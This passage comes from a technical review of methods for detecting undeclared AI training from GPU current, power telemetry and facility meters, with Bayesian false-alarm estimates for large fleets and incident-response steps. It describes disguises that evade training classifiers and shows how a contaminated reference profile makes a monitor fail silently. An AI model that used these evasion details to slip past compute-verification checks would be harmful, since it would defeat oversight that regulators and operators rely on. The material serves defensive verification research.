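Of the 930 ordinary recordings, 680 were of 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights each. Every model ran inference and three types of training, and each of these four tasks was recorded ten times. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying data and sitting idle.

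A random forest first classified each recording as AI work or other work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training".

An inspector could use a slower and cheaper probe than this one. In a typical recording, more than 98 per cent of the signal's power was below 20 kilohertz in every phase of the work, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. The classifier was still right 95 per cent of the time when the recordings were reduced to about 38,000 readings a second.

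The weight update was the most recognisable part of training, because the current became quieter while the GPU waited for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the depth of this dip by comparing the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording with its usual level:

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average}}{\text{median level}}$$

If the signal's median strength is 100 units and it falls to 32 during a weight update, the depth of the dip is 0.68. A steady series of forward passes has a depth near zero. An idle moment can also cause a dip, so the test also requires most of the signal during the dip to be at low frequencies, as in a weight update.

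The researchers made another 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings with three unfamiliar kinds of disguise and between 48 and 88 per cent of those with the fourth. Adding the dip test raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers designed that test with the fourth disguise in mind, so it may work less well against another. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the researchers give figures.

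These results look better than those from the built-in readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's speed is the reason. But the comparison is rough because the two studies used different disguises, models and GPUs.

The inference recordings also covered only models reading text, not generating replies. This made the test harder in one way, because reading text closely resembles the forward pass of a training step. But generating replies is a large part of a chatbot's work, and the test didn't measure how often the classifier would mistake this for training.

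### Checking for anything undeclared

A classifier needs examples of training workloads, and it may fail on a kind of training it has never seen. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which the inspector records the permitted work on the owner's chips and later flags anything that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on an H200 with a similar probe.

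The study used 23.4 hours of recordings of a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The detector worked as follows:

1. **Divide the recording.** Software calculated 25 features of each five-second window, none of which depended on the overall size of the current.
2. **Learn the declared work.** An algorithm called an isolation forest repeatedly split 680 windows of declared work at random values of random features. An unusual window ends up alone after few splits, while a typical one needs many.
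3. **Score new windows.** The fewer splits a window needs, the higher its score.
4. **Set the threshold.** A second set of 340 windows, half generating replies and half idle, provided scores for permitted work. The threshold was the 95th percentile of those scores, so 5 per cent of them were above it.
5. **Raise an alarm.** The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five were above the threshold.

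The standard formula for the score is

$$s = 2^{-h/c}$$

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and *c* is the number expected for a typical one. A typical window scores 0.5. The threshold in this study was 0.629, which a window reaches if the forest isolates it in about two-thirds of the usual number of splits.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including disguised ones, although the data used to build it included no training workloads. On a separate day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training within declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

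The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time, and the model generated replies for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the period was so short that the true rate during replies could be as high as about six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

An alarm from this detector indicates an undeclared workload, which is not necessarily training. It also flagged non-AI work and training runs that discarded their results. The detector suits an inspector whose agreement requires owners to declare every workload, and a cloud operator whose tenant has promised to run one service. Like ShadowScope, it is a poor fit for a tenant who is free to run new programs.

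Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled examples from the same GPU, and it too caught all 188 episodes. But checking against declared work needs no examples of what the owner might do wrong. Two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, which Kimpson rebuilt from their published recordings, did less well. One missed every window of the most difficult disguised run, and the other caught that run but also labelled all the legitimate prompt reading as training.

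### Why the reference profile must be complete and clean

The reference profile consists of one set of recordings that trains the detector to recognise permitted work and another that sets its threshold. Kimpson changed each set to see how the monitor would fail.

| Reference profile | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
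| Idle and prompt reading missing from both parts | Detected, but often during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle and prompt reading missing from the first part, idle included in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

If a profile is missing work from both parts, it triggers constant alarms while the machine is idle, so the inspector can tell that something is wrong.

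The failure in the last row is silent and much more dangerous. The detector had not learned to recognise idle windows, so it gave them high scores. Those windows also helped set the threshold, which rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor therefore missed the hidden training but seemed to work perfectly, because it raised no false alarms.

Even a small amount of training in the profile can also cause a silent failure. Suppose someone is training a model while the inspector records the 340 windows for the threshold, and 18 windows of training are added to them. Those 18 windows fill almost exactly the top 5 per cent of the resulting 358, which pushes the threshold to about the level where their scores begin. In the experiment, this was enough for the monitor to miss every window of the disguised run that most resembled permitted work. When training made up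 7 per cent of the recordings in the first part of the profile, the detector also accepted one common type of training as normal.

An inspector can test for a silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the one with the badly set threshold flagged 0.17 per cent. But this test would not have revealed the 18 stray windows, because the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training. The test has to include work that resembles what an owner might try to hide, so the inspector still needs some examples.

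The inspector should also supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. In a smaller experiment, a profile made from a few minutes of one session flagged 11 per cent of the same declared work in the rest of that session and 29 per cent on other days.

Even with a good profile, the margin was narrow. The lowest score in the most difficult disguised run was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The low false-positive rate was also partly luck, because the idle recordings used to set the threshold scored unusually high, which made the monitor less likely to raise false alarms on the test day.

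### From one chip to a data centre

Both probe studies used an H200 supplied by Amodo Design and measured one GPU at a time, with models of no more than 21 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested training on models of up to 70 billion weights and servers of up to eight GPUs, but they relied on the chips' own readings. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods on a full training cluster.

Training could be easier to identify on a cluster than on a single GPU in one respect, because the GPUs pause to exchange results, which makes the cluster's power rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) cite published measurements in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* in which power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. On a single A100, they found that each training step changed the power by only 0.4 per cent, because there was no other card to exchange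 results with.

They simulated a power meter for a whole facility, with software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Over five-minute periods, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With the most effective disguise they tried, 13 per cent of training runs went undetected for a full day.

The meter has to be fast enough to see the rhythm. If it reports the average over *τ* seconds, the share of a ripple at *f* cycles per second that remains in its readings is

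$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

If the power draw ripples once a second, averaging each reading over half a second preserves 64 per cent of the ripple. Averaging over a full second removes it, because every reading then covers one whole cycle. In the simulation, a one-second average reduced detection to 32 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues recommend at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Such a meter would probably miss many of the fast details that a probe beside a GPU picks up, because power supplies smooth them out.

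All of this evidence is simulated because companies do not share measurements of whole facilities. The researchers based their model of training on published data but had to build their own model of inference, which they have not compared with real recordings. If real inference has a more regular cycle than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms. Processing large batches of documents, for example, can produce a regular cycle without any training. Some data centres may also install equipment to smooth their power demand for the grid's benefit, which could flatten the signal from training too. The inspector would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

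Probes on individual GPUs avoid some of these problems but create practical ones. The H200 in these studies is an expansion card with its own power cable, and a coil is easy to clamp around that cable. GPUs mounted on a shared board, as in NVIDIA's large racks, may have no separate cable. Kimpson's probe also missed the current that reached the card through its PCIe slot. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second. At that rate, probes on all 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek V3 would produce about 71 terabytes a day unless each probe analysed its own data.

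An owner would have to let inspectors into the building to install the probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the inspectors would probably need to monitor the site continuously. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the inspectors would also need separate computers they trusted to analyse the results.

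## False alarms, detection delay and response in a large fleet

A false-positive rate that looks low in a test of one GPU can produce more alarms across a fleet than anyone could investigate.

### The chance that an alarm is real

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged job really is bad. If *p* is the share of all jobs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

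$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier had a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. Suppose a cloud operator allows only inference on some of its servers and uses this classifier to check 100,000 jobs, of which one in a thousand is forbidden training:

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 100 | 99 |
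| Permitted work | 99,900 | 3,057 |

Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms are real, or about 3 per cent. If one job in 100,000 is bad, the operator gets one real alarm and about 3,060 false ones, so 0.03 per cent of the alarms are real. The share was much higher in the study, where 97.4 per cent of the flagged windows were training, because more than half of the test data was training.

The calculation also understates false alarms because it assumes the monitor checks each job only once. The study's rates apply to 30-second windows, and a job that runs for a day has 2,880 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the monitor would falsely flag a permitted job about 88 times a day. The flags would probably cluster in the few jobs that most resemble training, and the operator could learn to recognise those jobs.

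For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of bad jobs, here 0.1 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari note that an operator can adjust their classifier's threshold without retraining it. A cloud company might raise the threshold to avoid accusing customers, while a regulator looking for hidden training might lower it and accept more false alarms.

### From one GPU to 100,000

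Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. If 100,000 GPUs produced alarms at the same rate, the total would be

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8.8} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ alarms an hour}$$

or about three a second. Kimpson did not make this extrapolation, and a single event is a weak basis for it. A 95 per cent Poisson interval, which assumes that alarms occur independently at a steady rate, shows how weak. After one observed event, the expected number could be as low as 0.025 or as high as 5.57. For the fleet, that is a range of about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour. Even the lowest figure means about 6,900 alarms a day.

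The GPUs were also idle for most of the test, so it is poor evidence about busy GPUs. The true rate for busy GPUs could be as high as 6.3 false alarms per GPU per hour. A fleet of 100,000 could therefore produce between 0 and 630,000 an hour.

An operator could get a much better estimate by running the monitor on the whole fleet for a few days without acting on its alarms. If the true rate were one false alarm a day across the fleet, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of three days without any. Three quiet days would therefore be good evidence of a rate below one a day, provided the fleet was doing its usual work and the monitor could still detect an attack.

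### Faults that look like attacks

Some alarms will have a real cause that is not an attack. Meta's figures for Llama 3 date from 2024, but newer fleets also fail constantly. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Several of the causes could be mistaken for an attack:

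| Cause | Share of interruptions | Attack with similar signs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 22.9% | Rowhammer |
| PCIe devices | 18.0% | Tampering with a DPU or network card |
| Faulty GPU calculation | 7.4% | Altered GPU kernels |
| System reboot | 5.6% | Replacement of firmware |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 5.5% | Altered weights |

One estimate is that a run on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If a fleet of that size faced one attack a month, it would have about 2,400 ordinary failures for every attack.

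Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, is the hardest fault to tell from tampering. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The cause was a faulty server, though an analyst might reasonably have suspected an attacker. Meta traced all 37 interruptions in this category to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

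*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance checked for such errors during 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which caused a visible failure. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours. Another apparent corruption came from a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong part of memory.

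A regular pattern of errors isn't good evidence of an attacker. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that the errors often recurred at regular intervals in the output. Most of the corrupted numbers had more than one flipped bit.

Memory repairs are just as ambiguous. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. One GPU replaced 254 memory rows after correctable errors, most of them in a sudden surge. NVIDIA tells operators to watch for this sign of Rowhammer, but this GPU was apparently just failing. It never reported an error code, and its server eventually stopped detecting it.

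A faulty card can make it look as if the job running on it is causing the errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that some failed only on particular GPU kernels or ranges of numbers. If only one tenant's job used those kernels, the errors would appear whenever that tenant had the card and stop when another tenant had it. Moving the job to another card is therefore a better way to tell whether the job or the card is at fault than waiting for the next tenant.

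The normal rate of faults also changes over time. When Meta added AMD's MI350X GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's, it saw new kinds of failure, including memory faults and silent data corruption. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures on those GPUs has since fallen by more than half from its peak. An alarm threshold set in the first months would now be out of date.

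### Which attacks a monitor can stop in time

An alarm can prevent harm only if someone or something acts on it before the attack is over. The table compares the speed of monitoring with the speed of the attacks described earlier.

| Time | Monitoring | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 millisecond | – | Final steps of the GPUThor memory attack |
| Milliseconds | Sentry stops an agent, according to NVIDIA | – |
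| About 10 milliseconds | A GPU stops its programs after finding a double-bit memory error | GPUThor can finish within this delay |
| 0.1 seconds | Gap between readings in the L40S study | – |
| 1 second | Gap between readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study | – |
| 3 seconds | Median delay of Kimpson's alarm | – |
| 30 seconds | Gap between readings on Lablup's cluster | – |
| Under 1 minute | – | Eclypsium's change to a running model |
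| 9 minutes | – | Copying 670 GB of weights at 10 gigabits per second |
| 4 days | – | Preparing GPUThor on a card with ECC on |
| Weeks | – | A large training run |

The 10 milliseconds in the table is the delay that Lin and colleagues exploited, not the length of their whole attack. A monitor that takes one reading a second has a 1% chance of taking a reading during that delay. Ten readings a second raise the chance to 10%, but a single reading would seldom be enough to identify an attack. NVIDIA's claimed response time for Sentry is short enough, but Sentry checks messages that cross the DPU, and hammering a GPU's memory doesn't send any messages across it.

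Monitoring can stop attacks that take a long time to succeed. A three-second detection delay is less than a millionth of a 54-day training run, so even a much slower alarm would be fast enough to stop forbidden training or cryptocurrency mining. Monitoring could also interrupt the theft of a large model. After three seconds at 10 gigabits per second, a thief would have about half a per cent of the model's 670 GB. The operator's response is likely to take longer than detection. Copying the whole model at that rate takes about nine minutes, so an analyst who takes ten minutes to read the alarm will be too late to stop the theft.

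An alarm usually cannot stop the last steps of a memory attack or the theft of an encryption key, only record them. The operator can then at least replace the exposed keys, but some spying through side channels leaves nothing to record.

Other attacks fall between these extremes. With ECC on, GPUThor's final steps are too fast to stop, but the attack takes days to prepare, which leaves time to stop it before then. A monitor probably couldn't prevent a change to a model's weights that took less than a minute, but comparing the weights with a clean copy every hour would limit the bad answers to about an hour's worth.

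Speed matters much less for a control that holds each request until the check is complete. If DOCA Vault takes an extra tenth of a second to check whether a program may read a file, the program waits.

### Responding to an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The owner may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. If the evidence does point to an intruder, a sensible response has six steps, several of which ByteDance already uses for faulty GPUs:

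1. Confirm the alarm with a second sensor that doesn't depend on the suspect host. A current probe could check an alarm from the GPU's own telemetry, for example.
2. Isolate the machine from the job scheduler and every network, including the BMC's, but leave it switched on.
3. Preserve the evidence by copying the logs, the contents of memory and the inputs the machine was processing.
4. Reset the machine and reinstall its firmware as well as its operating system. Fix the flaw that let the intruder in, and replace any passwords and keys the machine held.
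5. Attest the machine again, with a fresh nonce, before giving it new secrets.
6. Restore a trusted checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a training run's weights and progress. For inference, reload the original weights.

A machine that passes a retest may still be defective. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) found that AI chips already known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. At that rate, a test lasting an afternoon would usually miss the defect.

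Operators can isolate a fault before they find the exact GPU. ByteDance first removes the whole group of machines that contains the fault. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour and that engineers then take up to another hour to identify the faulty GPU offline.

Operators have to collect evidence before they reset a machine because a restart can erase it. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU in which a diagnostic tool found a memory fault. After a reboot the GPU passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later. An intruder's changes to GPU memory would also disappear in a restart, but they would not return, so the operator could not examine them later. On a confidential virtual machine the operator can't copy the memory, so it needs the tenant's help to collect this evidence.

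Going back to an old checkpoint can lose more GPU time than all the other steps. The newest checkpoint may already contain the attacker's changes, so the operator has to restore one saved before the intrusion began. Lablup's cluster normally saved a checkpoint every two and a quarter hours and used 480 of its GPUs for training. If an intruder had been altering that run for a week before anyone noticed, going back would have discarded about 80,000 GPU-hours of work. The operator also needs to keep old checkpoints where a compromised training server can't overwrite them.

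### The price of a false stop

If a false alarm stops a training run on 10,000 GPUs for 10 minutes, the cost is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{10}{60} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Salpekar and colleagues found that fully restarting training on nearly 100,000 GPUs takes about ten minutes. Their system trains several copies of the model at once and restarts only the one with the fault, which cuts the delay to three minutes.

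The run also loses any work since its last checkpoint, unless it can save one before stopping. When runs on Lablup's cluster ended abnormally, they lost 0.98 hours of work on average, and loading data on restart took another 33 minutes. The same losses on 10,000 GPUs would total about 15,000 GPU-hours, nine times the simple estimate.

With one bad job in a thousand, Rahman and Tajdari's rates gave about 31 false alarms for each real one. If every false alarm stopped a 10,000-GPU run for 10 minutes, the operator would lose over 51,000 GPU-hours for each attack it caught. That loss might be worth accepting to prevent the theft of a leading model, but not to catch a cryptocurrency miner on an eight-GPU server, which would take almost nine months to use that many GPU-hours.

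An operator should let an unconfirmed alarm trigger only actions that cause little disruption, such as taking more readings or blocking unfamiliar outgoing connections. Stopping a large run automatically makes sense only when the evidence is strong or the possible loss is enormous. Automatic stops also give an attacker an easy way to disrupt the run by setting off the alarm on purpose.

### Making alarms more reliable

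Requiring several flagged windows before raising an alarm, as Kimpson's monitor does, reduces false alarms less when errors come in clusters. The monitor flagged about 0.1 per cent of individual idle windows. If those errors had been independent, its rule of three flagged windows in five would have produced a false alarm in the idle part of the test only about once in 3,000 repeats, but it produced one on the first run. The errors were not independent because each window shared four of its five seconds with the next. Kimpson also tried rules from two windows in three to five in five. All of them caught every hidden training episode, and none raised more than four alarms during idle time.

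A second sensor can help much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates of 98.9 per cent for detection and 3.06 per cent for false alarms, each alarm multiplies the odds that a job is bad by about 32. If one job in a thousand is bad, a job flagged by one sensor has a 3 per cent chance of being bad, and a job flagged by both has a 51 per cent chance. Requiring both sensors to flag a job lowers the detection rate only slightly, to 97.8 per cent.

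But real sensors often detect different things, so requiring them to agree means missing attacks. Lei and colleagues tested several methods on eight machines known to corrupt data, and no single method caught all eight. In their system, any one of its lightweight checks can flag a possible error, which the system then confirms by repeating the calculation or comparing two runs of it. The system slowed training by 0.86 per cent in production.

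They also recorded 21 weaker warnings that the system had not confirmed. They traced 11 of these to faulty GPUs, so an operator who dismissed every unconfirmed warning would have missed useful evidence. Six more came from one GPU that passed offline tests, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are normal.

Operators should also test a monitor on work they know to be bad, including faults that are hard to detect. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector for corrupted training calculations that raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, which is another rate based on a single event. On two small language models, the detector caught 78 and 86 per cent of injected faults that changed 100,000 numbers, but only 41 and 43 per cent of those that changed ten. An operator who tested it only with large faults would greatly overestimate how often it catches small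 ones.

Extra sensors add little when they all fail together. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the defective GPUs had normal performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures, and their ECC error counts bore no relation to the corruption. A monitor that combined all four would have wrongly rated these GPUs as healthy, with high confidence. The reliable test was to repeat the same calculation on a healthy GPU and compare the results. An intruder who controls the host could also falsify all four readings at once.

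False alarms can coincide too. A software update may change the behaviour of every server overnight, making them all depart from their reference profiles. Lablup avoids this by comparing each server with the 59 others doing the same work, so a change that affects them all doesn't stand out. For the same reason, the comparison would miss an attacker who altered all 60 servers in the same way.
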